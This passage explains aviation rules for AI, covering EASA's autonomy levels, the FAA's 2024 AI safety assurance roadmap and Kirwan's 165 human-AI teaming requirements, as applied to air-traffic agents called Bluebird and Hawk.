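EASA grades AI systems by the role they leave to people. In Keane and colleagues' summary, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems are advanced automation that runs partly or entirely without supervision. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 because the agents can choose and carry out actions, with some scope for a human to override them. If Hawk only suggested clearances, it would belong at a lower level, even if it used the same rules.

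EASA published detailed guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 in 2024, but it would not cover the most independent agents. Keane and colleagues expect similar guidance from Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. The levels are a sensible way to decide how much evidence a system needs. But they describe who has authority, and a controller with the authority to override an instruction may not have enough time to do it.

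The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but does not itself impose requirements on manufacturers. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and working within existing aviation safety rules. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and use it.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then leave unchanged, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A learning system could pass an exam like Bluebird's in August and behave differently by October. Hawk does not learn from data, but its developers would still have to retest it whenever they changed its rules.

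Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) is much more detailed. It lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to the organisation's readiness for the system. Designers can use them to check whether people will be able to understand the AI, work with it and deal with its failures. An EASA level does not establish this. Kirwan tried the requirements on three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for an airport control tower. The trials suggest that design teams find the list usable, but cannot show that it prevents accidents. None of the prototypes was an agent controlling high-altitude traffic.
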